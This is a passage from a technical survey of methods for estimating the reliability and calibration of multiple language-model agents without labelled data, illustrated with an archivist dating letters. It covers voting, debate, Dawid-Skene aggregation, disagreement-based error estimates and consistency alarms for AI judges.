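Agents that are usually wrong could also abstain from voting. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, models agents that practise on questions with known answers and vote only if they are confident enough that their reliability is above one half. Each agent starts by treating every reliability from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After three right answers and two wrong ones, it puts the chance that its reliability is above one half at 66%, so it would vote under a confidence threshold of 50% but not 75%.

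In Karge's simulations, half the agents are right 35% of the time and half are right 75% of the time, and each gets 19 practice questions. With a threshold of 50%, an agent votes if it got at least ten right. About 99% of the strong agents and 9% of the weak ones vote, so the voters' average reliability is 72%, compared with 55% for the whole group. With 50 agents, the majority is right about 99% of the time, compared with 73% if everyone votes. A very high threshold makes the result worse because strong agents begin to abstain too.

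Karge's jury theorem gives a lower limit on the chance that the majority is right:

1 − exp( −(Σ (2*p*ᵢ − 1)*v*ᵢ)² / (2 Σ ((*T* − 1)(2*p*ᵢ − 1)² + 4)) )

where *p*ᵢ is an agent's reliability, *v*ᵢ is its chance of voting and *T* − 1 is the number of practice questions. For the 50 agents, the formula guarantees only 17%, far below the actual 99%, so it says little about a group of this size. It is more useful for proving that the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. This requires the average reliability to stay above one half by a fixed margin, and every agent with a reliability of at least one half to keep some minimum chance of voting.

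The theorem also assumes the agents err independently, but language models usually don't, and Karge hasn't tested the method on them. An agent learns only its average reliability, so a strong agent would still vote on the one letter it confidently gets wrong.

### The early case for discussion

Corrected weights and abstention do not change the agents' answers. Discussion could improve those answers, and early results suggested that it could improve the agents' confidence estimates too. *Confidence Calibration and Rationalization for LLMs via Multi-Agent Deliberation* (Yang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method called Collaborative Calibration. A first set of agents, with different prompts and tools, answers the question. A second set then argues for those answers, with agents assigned to each answer in proportion to its votes. These agents rate each other's arguments, and another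 agent with a search tool checks their facts. Each agent then reads one argument for its answer and one against, votes again and revises its confidence.

With GPT-3.5, the method had a lower ECE than earlier methods on four of six tasks. On ambiguously worded questions, for example, its ECE was 0.026, compared with 0.052 for the best alternative. But on two of those four tasks, its Brier score was worse than that of a simpler method that combined stated confidence with repeated answers. Some of the gain may have come from the search and programming tools rather than the discussion. The method needs some labels because Yang and colleagues used a validation set to choose the first agents.

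In a later and much less favourable comparison, *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced the whole Collaborative Calibration procedure with one prompt that told a single model to imagine a discussion among experts. This shortcut had an average ECE of 0.225 on five benchmarks, worse than the 0.180 from simply using the winning answer's share of the vote as the confidence. The result is evidence against the shortcut, but it doesn't test real deliberation among agents.

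### What discussion does to disputed questions

Newer experiments with real exchanges show that discussion corrects many errors but can make the remaining ones unanimous. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B answer ten-option questions in eight subjects. The models answered separately, then went through three rounds of discussion in which each saw a summary of the others' reasoning and probabilities. They initially disagreed on 1,963 of 4,158 questions. They were unanimously wrong on 14.2% of these after one round and 23.9% after three. The final figure ranged from 12.1% in mathematics to 34.8% in law.

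The majority vote was still more accurate after discussion in all eight subjects, rising from 67.6% to 80.0% in engineering but only from 81.5% to 82.3% in psychology. At least 69% of the disputed questions ended in unanimous correct answers. The rise in unanimous errors partly reflects disputes that took longer to settle.

However, discussion makes unanimity harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues' counts imply that a unanimous final answer was right 94% to 95% of the time if the models had agreed before the discussion, but only 74% to 76% if they had disagreed at first. An archivist can use this difference without labels by saving each agent's first answer and treating agreement that appeared only after discussion as weaker evidence.

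The outcome of a discussion depends heavily on how many agents are right at the start. *One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) tested groups of small open-weight models on multiple-choice questions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, groups that began mostly right reached the right answer 71% to 100% of the time, while groups that began mostly wrong did so at most 32% of the time. A majority vote without discussion would have failed on many of the same questions, but it would have left dissenting votes as a warning, which discussion can remove.

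Showing agents each other's confidence made no difference to how often groups settled on a wrong answer. The number of agents on each side mattered more in these groups than their confidence, and a correct minority usually lost. This suggests that one agent's high stated confidence is not enough to win over the rest. Hu showed agents their peers' answers without any arguments, to isolate social pressure, so a confident agent with a persuasive argument might still win them over.

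Ideally, an agent would accept changes to its answer that correct errors and refuse those that introduce new ones. Hu points out that a change is harmful exactly when the first answer was right, so an agent can filter changes only as well as it can tell whether its first answer was right. For example, Qwen2.5-7B correctly said that heat moves from a hand to an ice cube, then changed its answer when three peers chose the reverse. To refuse that change, it would have had to identify its first answer as correct. The best signals from six model families predicted whether the first answer was right with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.89. A filter that caught about 95% of the harmful changes also blocked most of the helpful ones.

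Increasing the group from 6 to 24 agents didn't help, and groups of different models scored 60% to 66% on TruthfulQA, below their best member's 71% to 77%. Models abandoned right answers about 2.2 times as often when shown a panel that unanimously gave a wrong answer as when shown a divided one. An archivist who lets agents confer should therefore show them the dissenting dates as well as the most popular one. Hu also recommends adding outside evidence before agents revise their answers, as Collaborative Calibration does with a search tool.

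### Who sees whose answers

Huang and colleagues compared five communication structures, using agents built from four small models with five prompts each. In one structure, the agents didn't communicate. In a debate, every agent saw all the others' first answers and could revise its own. In a chain, each agent saw the answers of those before it. In a tree, pairs of agents passed answers up towards a single agent at the top. In a hub, only one agent saw the others' answers.

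They first tested whether the winning answer's share of the vote works as a measure of confidence. The share was often too low on trivia questions and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, because agents that were wrong gave many different answers. If nine of 15 agents date a letter to 1843 and the other six each name a different year, the share is 60%, but 1843 may well be more than 60% likely to be correct because no other year has more than one vote. On TruthfulQA, the share was often too high because many agents gave the same wrong answer.

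The average ECE of the vote share was 0.180 without communication. It was lower for debates (0.146), trees (0.148) and hubs (0.176), but higher for chains (0.195). ECE varied more between benchmarks than between these structures.

Huang and colleagues also compared each agent's answer with the one it gave alone. The table shows the share of right answers that became wrong ("lost") and the share of wrong answers that became right ("fixed").

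| Structure | GSM8K, lost | GSM8K, fixed | TruthfulQA, lost | TruthfulQA, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 6.0% | 24.9% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Debate | 5.9% | 54.7% | 25.6% | 11.1% |
| Tree | 6.6% | 43.7% | 30.5% | 7.5% |
| Chain | 6.1% | 54.5% | 31.7% | 9.5% |

The hub row suggests that much of the change is random, although Huang and colleagues attribute the losses to communication. All but one of the hub's agents answered without seeing anyone else's answer, and they still lost 23.1% of their right answers on TruthfulQA, presumably because a model's answers vary from run to run. The chain lost about 9 points more than the hub, and the debate only 2 or 3 more. On GSM8K, debate fixed twice as many wrong answers as the hub without losing more right ones.

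These results fit Hu's finding about starting points. The published rates imply that agents working alone were right about 81% of the time on GSM8K and 22% on TruthfulQA. Copying its peers would therefore usually improve an agent's answers on GSM8K, but usually not on TruthfulQA.

### Comparing the group with a copy that never communicated

Huang and colleagues' remedy, CAGE-CAL, runs the same agents on the same question twice, once with communication and once without. It represents each run as a network that links agents that tended to succeed or fail together on similar training questions. The network for the run with communication also records which agents saw which others' answers. A trained model compares the two networks and estimates the chance that the group's answer is right.

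On average, CAGE-CAL reduced the ECE from 0.180 for the vote share to 0.056 and raised AUROC from 0.73 to 0.84. It worked nearly as well on communication structures left out of its training. But it needs labelled training questions, and a simple correction of the vote share using labels already reduced the ECE to 0.070. Its main benefit is therefore better ranking. Little of that seems to come from the copy that never communicated, since adding it raised AUROC from 0.813 to 0.819, less than the variation between runs. Most of the gain came from modelling which agents fail together.

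### Sending some unanimous answers to an expert

Wang and colleagues leave the discussion as it is and try to detect when its result is unsafe. They use prediction sets, which are lists of answers built to contain the right one a chosen share of the time, here 95%. The method averages the probabilities that the models give each option. On a labelled half of the questions, it finds a cut-off that the right answer's average probability meets about that often. For a new question, it lists every option that meets the cut-off. If the list has one answer, the system uses it, and if it has several, an expert chooses among them.

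Even when all the models choose the same answer, the resulting list can contain several answers, because the models may assign some probability to other options. The table shows how often this happened after the last round.

| Subject | Unanimous errors | Share flagged | Share of unanimous right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 35 | 11.4% | 0.6% |
| Physics | 58 | 70.7% | 8.4% |
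| Chemistry | 63 | 82.5% | 18.8% |
| Law | 162 | 97.5% | 95.9% |
| All eight subjects | 586 | 81.9% | 31.9% |

Accepting only the unflagged unanimous answers would have raised accuracy from 85% to about 96%, but an expert would have had to review the other 39%. In law, the method flagged almost every answer because an alternative needed only a 0.3% probability to trigger a flag. In mathematics, the cut-off was 26%, and the method rarely flagged wrong unanimous answers because the models seldom gave any alternative that much probability.

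The 95% target is an average over all questions of the same kind, so accuracy on unanimous answers can be lower. In mathematics, the lists contained the right answer 94.5% of the time, but the method flagged only 4 of the 35 unanimous errors. The guarantee also requires new questions to resemble the labelled ones, and it doesn't hold if the system stops the discussion as soon as a list shrinks to one answer.

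A much simpler rule did about as well. It asks an expert whenever the top answer's average probability is below 95%, and it flagged 79.4% of the unanimous errors and 26.8% of the unanimous right answers. It needs no labels, so an archivist could apply it immediately. But it gives no guarantee, and without labelled letters the archivist wouldn't know how many wrong dates it misses.

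## Estimating reliability from agreement alone

Suppose four agents each judge whether the 10,000 letters in an archive date from before 1850, and they agree on every letter. They may all be right every time or all be wrong every time, and the archivist would see the same answers in either case. No calculation can separate the two cases, so every method that estimates reliability without labels has to assume something about how agents make mistakes.

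The problem remains even when the agents disagree on some yes/no answers. If every letter really dated from the other side of 1850, an agent that was right on 90% of the letters would be right on only 10%, but its answers would be the same. The archivist can rule out this reversal by assuming that the agents beat chance, but many other possibilities remain. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) allows models' errors to depend on each other in any way, since models share training data and methods. Under that assumption, any way of dividing the letters into early and late fits the answers equally well, so the answers can at best limit a model's reliability to a range.

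To get a single figure, most methods assume conditional independence, the same condition that Condorcet's jury theorem places on voters' errors.

### Three agents and three agreement rates

On yes/no questions, three agents are enough if their errors are independent and each agent is equally reliable on early and late letters. Two agents agree when both are right or both are wrong, so agents with reliabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ agree at a rate of

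*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

The algebra is easier on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. Let *a* = 2 × reliability − 1 for each agent and *c* = 2 × agreement rate − 1 for each pair. The formula then becomes *c*₁₂ = *a*₁*a*₂, and the other pairs give *c*₁₃ = *a*₁*a*₃ and *c*₂₃ = *a*₂*a*₃. Multiplying *c*₁₂ by *c*₁₃ and dividing by *c*₂₃ cancels agents 2 and 3:

*a*₁² = *c*₁₂ × *c*₁₃ / *c*₂₃

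Suppose agents 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the letters, agents 1 and 3 on 66%, and agents 2 and 3 on 62%. The values of *c* are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so *a*₁² is 0.64 and *a*₁ is either 0.8 or −0.8. If it is 0.8, the three reliabilities are 90%, 80% and 70%. If it is −0.8, they are 10%, 20% and 30%, which fits the agreement rates equally well. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) points out that even an exact solution for independent errors leaves two possible evaluations, and choosing between them requires outside knowledge.

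With three or more possible answers, the mirror image can disappear. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Jury, Not an Electorate* that the answers then determine every agent's reliability, even if all the agents do worse than random guessing. Their proof compares the agreement rates of pairs and triples of agents. This works because agents that beat chance concentrate on one answer, while agents that do worse than chance avoid one answer and spread over the rest. With only two answers, the two cases look alike because avoiding one answer means choosing the other. The proof assumes that agents err independently and that their errors fall evenly on the wrong answers, which is a strong assumption when one wrong answer is especially tempting.

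The method also needs many letters, because small errors in the agreement rates grow when the rates are multiplied and divided. In the example, 1,000 unlabelled letters would give agent 1's reliability to within about 5 points with 95% confidence, and about 140 labelled letters would give the same precision.

### When two agents share errors

Suppose the true reliabilities are still 90%, 80% and 70%, but agents 2 and 3 learned to date handwriting from the same faulty guide. They are now both wrong on 15% of the letters, instead of the 6% expected if their errors were independent, and they agree on 80% instead of 62%. Agent 1 agrees with each of them as often as before.

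| Agent | True reliability | Estimate if all errors are independent | Estimate if agents 2 and 3 share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 97% |
| 3 | 70% | 70% | 82% |

The formula now ranks the best agent as the worst. It attributes the extra agreement between agents 2 and 3 to high accuracy, so agent 1's disagreements with them look like errors. This mistake can't be detected from the three agreement rates, because three equations with three unknowns can fit them exactly.

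A fourth agent would reveal that something is wrong. Suppose it is right 75% of the time and makes its errors independently. The archivist can now estimate agent 1's reliability from three different trios, and gets 75% using agents 2 and 3 but 90% using either of the other pairs. The answers alone can't explain this mismatch, because they fit both the true situation and one in which agents 1 and 4 share errors and the four reliabilities are 75%, 97%, 82% and 66%. Adding a fifth independent agent would identify which pair shares errors, provided only one pair does.

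Errors common to every agent are harder to detect. In the earlier example, 15% of the letters fool all the agents, and every pair agrees on about 91% of the letters. The formula therefore gives each agent a reliability of 95%, when each is actually right 80% of the time. Adding more such agents doesn't expose the error, because every pair agrees equally often and so every trio gives the same estimate. Real models can also be far from independent. Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones.

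### Dawid and Skene's model

The three-agent formula uses only agreement rates between pairs. Dawid and Skene's 1979 model uses each agent's answer to each question, so it can handle any number of agents and also estimate the probability that each answer is correct. An early use was estimating the accuracy of doctors who reviewed medical charts. The model assumes that every question has a hidden true answer and that the agents' errors are independent given that answer. The full model gives each agent a separate error rate for each kind of mistake, since an agent might often misdate 1850s letters to the 1840s but rarely do the reverse. A simpler "one-coin" version gives each agent a single reliability.

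The archivist could calculate the reliabilities from the true dates, or the probable dates from the reliabilities, but has neither. Expectation maximisation starts with a guess, then alternates between improving the estimates of the reliabilities and those of the dates. Suppose the three agents with independent errors are unanimous on 51 of 100 letters, and that agent 1 is alone in its answer on 11, agent 2 on 15 and agent 3 on 23. These counts produce the agreement rates of 74%, 66% and 62%.

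1. Guess a reliability for each agent, such as 70%.
2. Use these reliabilities to calculate the probability of each answer. A unanimous answer gets 0.7³/(0.7³ + 0.3³) = 93%, and an answer with two votes against one gets 70%.
3. Treat these probabilities as partial labels and calculate each agent's reliability again. Agent 1 gave 51 answers with a probability of 93%, 38 with a probability of 70% and 11 with a probability of 30%, so its new reliability is the average, 77%. Agents 2 and 3 get 76% and 72%.
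4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing. Here they settle at 90%, 80% and 70%.

At that point, the model no longer treats all two-to-one votes alike. If agent 3 is the odd one out, the other two agents' answer has a 94% chance of being right. If agent 1 is the odd one out, the chance is only 51%. The same choices result from giving each agent's vote a weight of

ln(*pm* / (1 − *p*))

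where *p* is the agent's reliability and *m* is the number of other candidate answers. On a yes/no question, the three weights are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85, so agents 2 and 3 together barely outvote agent 1.

The result depends on the starting point. If the archivist starts with reliabilities of 30%, the procedure settles on the mirror image. The procedure also can't correct a false assumption of independence. When agents 2 and 3 share errors, it reaches the same wrong reliabilities as the formula and then follows agent 2 on every letter. Its average confidence is 97%, but it is right on only 80% of the letters. Agent 1 alone is right on 90%, and a plain majority vote is right on 83%.

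### Nine small models without labels

Rozza and colleagues tested the one-coin version on nine models with up to 3 billion parameters, using 1,560 questions. Most were multiple-choice questions on science, common sense and academic subjects, and 120 were school maths problems. Each model answered every question eight times, so the method could use the spread of its answers instead of a single vote. They fitted the reliabilities to the answers on half the questions, without labels, then measured accuracy on the other half, and repeated this with ten different splits.

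| How the answer was chosen | Labels needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | No | 63.0% |
| Spread of answers, equal weights | No | 71.4% |
| Best single model | To identify it | 75.0% |
| Spread of answers, weights fitted to labels | Yes | 76.2% |
| Spread of answers, weights fitted without labels | No | 76.9% |

Rozza and colleagues found no significant difference between the two sets of fitted weights. Once they allowed for chance variation in both the questions and the fitting, the 95% interval for the advantage of the label-free weights ran from −0.6 to 2.0 points. On questions where at least one model's top guess was right but didn't win the vote outright, the method got 55.5% right, compared with 6.2% for majority voting.

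This is good evidence that agreement can show which models deserve more weight, but these models were fairly easy to rank because their individual accuracies ranged from 24% to 75%. With four agents of similar ability, an archivist would gain less from weighting and run a greater risk that shared errors would determine the ranking. Most of the gain over the best single model also came from the maths problems, where that model was relatively weak and others were better.

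An estimator can rank models well and still misjudge their accuracy. Rozza and colleagues ran two related label-free estimators on the multiple-choice questions, one of which uses the agreement rates between pairs of models. For both, the estimated and true accuracies had a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical order. But both overestimated every model's accuracy, by an average of 14 points for the estimator based on pairs and 10 for the other. The estimates were therefore useful for choosing the best model but far too high to report as its accuracy.

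The fitting can also fail completely. One variant, which counted each model's eight answers as a single piece of evidence, failed in 58 of the 84 possible groups of three models, where its accuracy averaged 15.8%, far below chance. The fit treated nearly every answer as a mistake shared by all three models, so it gave each model a negative weight and chose answers with little support. When all nine models gave one answer per question, a similar solution with about 9% accuracy fitted the data better than the useful one. The procedure avoided this solution only because it started from reliabilities of 60% instead of 30%. A better fit to unlabelled answers therefore does not show that the estimated reliabilities are more accurate.

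This kind of collapse is usually detectable without labels. In one split, the collapsed fits chose the most common answer on 17% of questions, while the other fits of the same variant chose it on 67%. A warning below 40% would have caught 54 of the 58 collapsed groups and wrongly flagged 2 of the other 26. The check assumes that the most common answer is usually right, so it again relies on the agents beating chance.

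### Good weights and bad confidence

The label-free weights matched the label-fitted ones for accuracy, but the probabilities they produced were nearly useless as confidence estimates. The chosen answers had an average probability of 99.1%, but only 76.9% of them were right, and the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.223.

One cause is that Rozza and colleagues' method counts a model's eight answers as eight independent pieces of evidence about the truth, although they all come from one model with one set of mistaken beliefs. Counting the same evidence repeatedly doesn't change which answer scores highest, but it raises that answer's probability. Suppose one answer is three times as likely as its only rival, which gives it a 75% chance of being right. If the method counts the same evidence eight times, the answer becomes 3⁸ = 6,561 times as likely as its rival, and its probability rises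 above 99.9%. Counting the eight answers as one piece of evidence lowered the average confidence to 91.7% and the ECE to 0.155, with almost the same accuracy.

Shared errors account for some of the remaining overconfidence. When two of the nine models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 10 to 12 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent. In the example with letters that every agent gets wrong, shared errors distort the confidence but not the weights. All the agents get the same inflated reliability of 95%, so their weights are equal, as they should be. But the model assigns a probability above 99.9% to a unanimous answer from three of them, when such answers are right 82.5% of the time.

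Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* that an aggregator's probabilities are perfectly calibrated if they come from a correct description of how the voters make mistakes. Dawid and Skene's procedure has to estimate that description, so calibration isn't guaranteed if the voters aren't independent or the estimates are poor. A plain vote share tends instead to understate the chance that the winning answer is right. If many independent voters are each right 70% of the time, the winning answer's share settles near 70%, while its chance of being right approaches 100%. Singer and colleagues also prove that, for large crowds of independent voters, a weighted or unweighted vote share is calibrated only if the voters' average accuracy approaches 100%.

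They measured both kinds of error on 39 sets of answers from people and two from a group of 11 language models. People and models both answered one set of 800 items about whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives the ECE in percentage points.

| Answers | Share of the vote | Dawid and Skene's model |
|---|---|---|
| People, average of 39 sets | 12.0 | 13.6 |
| People, sentence pairs | 16.9 | 6.8 |
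| Language models, the same sentence pairs | 1.5 | 8.9 |
| Language models, questions on clinical knowledge | 9.2 | 17.1 |

On the sentence pairs, Dawid and Skene's model was better calibrated than the vote share when people gave the answers, but worse when language models did. Shared errors could explain the reversal, because they keep a majority's accuracy closer to its share of the vote. There were only two sets of answers from language models, and six of the 11 models were from the Qwen family, so this is a reason for caution with Dawid and Skene's probabilities but doesn't prove that vote shares are safe. Singer and colleagues propose a correction that needs labels. They average the two kinds of probability and then apply temperature scaling, which lowered the ECE of Dawid and Skene's model on the clinical questions from 17.1 to 7.3 points.

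An alternative is to model the shared errors directly. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) uses a model from physics with a term for how strongly each pair of judges' answers are linked. It proves that, when judges share errors, a method that assumes independence can remain worse than the best possible one even with unlimited judges, because it counts repeated agreement as new evidence. But the assumed model of dependence can also be wrong. Rozza and colleagues added a wrong answer that could attract several models at once, and accuracy fell by 0.4 to 0.6 points.

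### Disagreement as an estimate of error

Another approach treats the disagreement rate as the error rate. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in random details, such as the order of the training images. In one test with ten image categories, classifiers trained on the same images in different orders had an average error rate of 33.5% and disagreed with each other on 30.2% of new images. When the training images and starting weights also differed, the figures were 33.6% and 34.8%. The closeness of the two rates is surprising because two classifiers that are each wrong a third of the time could disagree on anywhere from none to two-thirds of the images.

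Jiang and colleagues prove that the rate at which two training runs disagree equals the error rate of a single run, on average over runs, if the runs are calibrated as a group. In a calibrated group, an answer given by 80% of the runs is right 80% of the time. Suppose 80% of runs say "before 1850" for each of 100 letters. Two random runs disagree when one says "before" and the other doesn't, which happens on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the letters. If the group is calibrated, 80 of the letters really are from before 1850. A random run gets 16 of those wrong (20% of 80) and 16 of the other 20 wrong (80% of 20), so its error rate is also 32%.

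If only 60 of the letters are from before 1850, a random run gets 12 of those wrong and 32 of the others, so its error rate is 44%. The disagreement rate is still 32%, because the answers haven't changed.

Kirsch and Gal (2022) base their objection on this in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*. The equality holds if the group is calibrated on the questions at hand, but checking this requires the labels that the method was supposed to replace. Assuming that earlier calibration still holds is risky. In Kirsch and Gal's tests of 25 image classifiers, calibration got worse as the classifiers disagreed more, and worse still on images from a different source. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the circularity but think calibration is a fair assumption when new data resembles the training data. Even so, error in Kirsch and Gal's tests still rose almost in a straight line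 with disagreement, so disagreement may show which of two boxes of letters is harder even when it gives the wrong error rate for both.

For agents that answer yes/no questions, the assumption is about how often they are wrong together. Two agents disagree when one is wrong and the other is right. If they have the same error rate, their disagreement rate equals it only if each agent is wrong on half of the questions the other gets wrong. The table compares this rule with the three-agent formula when every agent is actually wrong on 20% of the letters.

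| How errors are shared | Disagreement between two agents | Error estimated by assuming independence | Error estimated from disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% | 20% | 32% |
| If one is wrong, the other is wrong half the time | 20% | 11% | 20% |
| 15% of letters fool every agent | 9% | 5% | 9% |

Each rule is correct only when its assumption holds, and both greatly overestimate reliability on letters that every agent gets wrong. Jiang and colleagues' evidence comes from image classifiers trained in nearly identical ways, so it gives an archivist little reason to expect different language models to share errors in exactly the proportion needed.

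### Alarms that need no independence

Disagreement alone puts an upper limit on the agents' average reliability. When three agents disagree on a letter, at least one of them is wrong. In the first example, they disagree on 49 of 100 letters, so at least 49 of their 300 answers are wrong and their average reliability can't exceed 84%. Their true average is 80%. This limit doesn't depend on how the agents' errors are related.

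Corrada-Emmanuel has developed the same logic into an alarm. The user sets a requirement, for example that every agent must be right on more than half of the early letters and more than half of the late ones. Suppose agent 1 says "before 1850" for 80 of 100 letters and agent 2 says it for 20. If 40 or more of the letters are early, agent 2 has recognised at most half of them. If fewer than 40 are early, more than 60 are late, and agent 1 has recognised less than half of those because it called only 20 letters late. So at least one agent fails the requirement, whatever the true dates are.

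*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes the general method. It goes through every possible split of the questions by correct answer. For each split, it checks whether the agents could all meet the requirement, given the answers they gave. The alarm goes off only if they couldn't under any split. It therefore gives no false alarms, provided the questions have correct answers, but it can't identify the failing agent. In the example, agent 1 fails if ten letters are early and agent 2 fails if 90 are.

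Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues tried a version of this on three language models that marked another model's answers to 281 arithmetic problems. Mistral Large marked 27 answers as wrong, so it could have caught more than half of the wrong answers only if there were fewer than 54. GPT-4 Turbo marked 234 as wrong and accepted the other 47, so it could have accepted more than half of the right answers only if there were fewer than 94 of them, and therefore more than 187 wrong ones. Both conditions can't hold, so at least one of the two models had to be failing. In fact, both were. Mistral Large had caught 26 of the 237 wrong answers, and GPT-4 Turbo had accepted 21 of the 44 right ones. The third model, Claude Haiku, met the requirement.

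The alarm can prove that an agent is failing, but not how badly. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025), GPT-4 and a panel of researchers compared 25 pairs of chatbot replies, choosing the better reply or calling a tie. GPT-4 preferred the second reply in 18 pairs, and the panel did so in 10. The alarm goes off for any accuracy requirement above 46%, so at least one judge was right no more than 46% of the time on at least one kind of pair. Measured against the majority view of human experts, GPT-4 recognised only 14% of the ties. But human experts often disagree about such comparisons, and Corrada-Emmanuel notes that the alarm can't distinguish failing judges from a test that has no correct answers.

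The simplest version of the alarm uses only how often each agent gives each answer. It would miss two agents that each label 50 letters "early" but disagree on every letter. A stronger version that compares answers letter by letter would catch them, because two agents that always disagree on a yes/no question can't both be right more than half the time. No version can detect a fault in agents that agree on every letter, because they could all be right.

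## Calibrating without labels from repeated answers or a reference model

Often there is only one model to calibrate. Suppose the archivist's only assistant gives 90% confidence on most letters, and the archivist wants a better confidence figure for each date. Researchers have tried replacing the missing labels with the model's own repeated answers, a second model that they believe to be better calibrated, and the laws of probability. Like every method without labels, each of these requires an assumption.

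### Learning from a second answer

Self-consistency gives a usable confidence estimate without labels, but asking every question ten times takes ten times as much compute. *Unsupervised Confidence Calibration for Reasoning LLMs from a Single Generation* (ICML 2026) does the repeated sampling in advance. The model answers a set of unlabelled questions many times, and a small predictor learns to estimate from one answer how often the others would agree with it. The model then answers each new question once, and the predictor estimates its confidence. The earlier *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration* (2025) uses a similar target but weights each sampled answer by the model's confidence in it.

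*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026), a revised version of the ICML work, needs much less computation for the preparation because it asks each question only twice and records whether the two answers agree. If an answer has a self-consistency of 70%, a second answer has a 70% chance of matching it. A single match or mismatch reveals little about one letter, but the share of matches over 100 similar letters is a good estimate of their average self-consistency.

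Suppose the assistant dates 400 unlabelled letters twice, and the archivist groups them by the token probability of the first date.

| Token probability | Letters | Second date agrees | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 100 | 56% | 53% |
| 0.8 | 100 | 50% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 100 | 80% | 80% |

The last column comes from isotonic regression, which fits a series of steps that never go down as the score rises. The agreement rate drops as the token probability rises from 0.7 to 0.8, so the procedure merges those two groups and gives both their average rate. After the fit, a date with a token probability of 0.9 gets 80% confidence, and the assistant needs to answer only once.

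This changes the confidence figures but can't improve their ranking, so Zollo and colleagues also tried learning a new score. They trained a simple predictor on the model's activations at the end of its answer to estimate whether another answer would agree, then applied isotonic regression using a separate set of questions. Activations from a different, openly available model worked almost as well, so the method can be used with commercial models whose activations are private.

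They tested nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on two sets of maths problems and three sets of science and trivia questions. Some models couldn't follow the answer format on the science and trivia sets, which left 36 combinations of model and dataset. Each combination had 400 unlabelled questions for calibration and 600 for testing. The table gives averages over all 36.

| Confidence | Labels needed | Answers per new question | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
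|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | No | 1 | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Stated confidence | No | 2 | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| Token probability, corrected by agreement | No | 1 | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| Learned score, corrected by agreement | No | 1 | 0.084 | 0.159 | 0.708 |
| Self-consistency | No | 100 | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |
| Learned score, trained on labels | Yes | 1 | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 |

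Agreement between pairs of answers removed about two-thirds of the calibration error in token probabilities. It improved ranking much less. The learned score raised AUROC from 0.655 to 0.708, while 100 answers per question gave 0.836. The version trained on labels reached only 0.732, so most of the gap comes from having just one answer to judge. An archivist who mainly wants to know which dates to check may do better to generate repeated answers.

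The preparation also has to use questions similar to those the model will face. When Zollo and colleagues calibrated on one set of maths problems and tested on another, corrected token probabilities had an ECE of 0.140, worse than the 0.101 of uncorrected ones. The learned score did slightly better than both, at 0.095. Since the method needs no labels, the archivist can repeat the preparation for each new box of letters.

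### When the model repeats its mistake

Zollo and colleagues prove that their confidence becomes calibrated as the number of unlabelled questions grows, whatever score they start from. But it becomes calibrated to self-consistency, not correctness. They relate the two as follows:

error against correctness ≤ error against self-consistency + average gap between self-consistency and accuracy

The gap is defined over answers with the same reported confidence. Adding unlabelled questions reduces only the error against self-consistency. The guaranteed upper bound on that error falls roughly as the inverse sixth root of the number of questions, so halving the bound takes about 64 times as many. The size of the gap cannot be estimated from unlabelled questions, however many there are.

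In these tests, the gap was small for maths and larger for the other questions. Self-consistency had an ECE of 0.037 on maths problems and 0.144 on science and trivia. This fits the finding that wrong answers to maths problems tend to differ between attempts, whereas a false belief about a fact produces the same wrong answer every time. If an unusual letterhead makes the assistant date an 1862 letter to the 1840s in all 100 attempts, its self-consistency is 100%, and a predictor trained on such letters will learn to be confident in the wrong date.

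Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, tested using a model's majority answer as the label. Their method keeps a record of the model's past attempts at tasks, with its stated confidence and whether it succeeded. For a new task, the method finds the 50 most similar attempts, counting stated confidence as part of the similarity, and calculates their success rate. The model then reads some of these records and revises its confidence, and the method averages the revised confidence with the success rate. With true outcomes in the record, the method ranked answers at least as well as ten-sample self-consistency in 23 of 24 comparisons.

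Zhang and colleagues then replaced the true outcomes with the model's own majority answers, counting any attempt that matched the majority as a success. On questions where the majority was wrong, confidence was 0.13 to 0.25 higher than with true outcomes, because the model's confident failures were recorded as successes and then used as evidence for the next failure.

The drop in AUROC depended on how often the majority answer was right. Where it matched the true answer at least 86% of the time, AUROC fell by only 0.02. Where it was unreliable, AUROC fell by 0.14 to 0.24. Overall, a record with the model's own labels did worse than one with no outcomes, which used only the confidence the model had stated on similar tasks.

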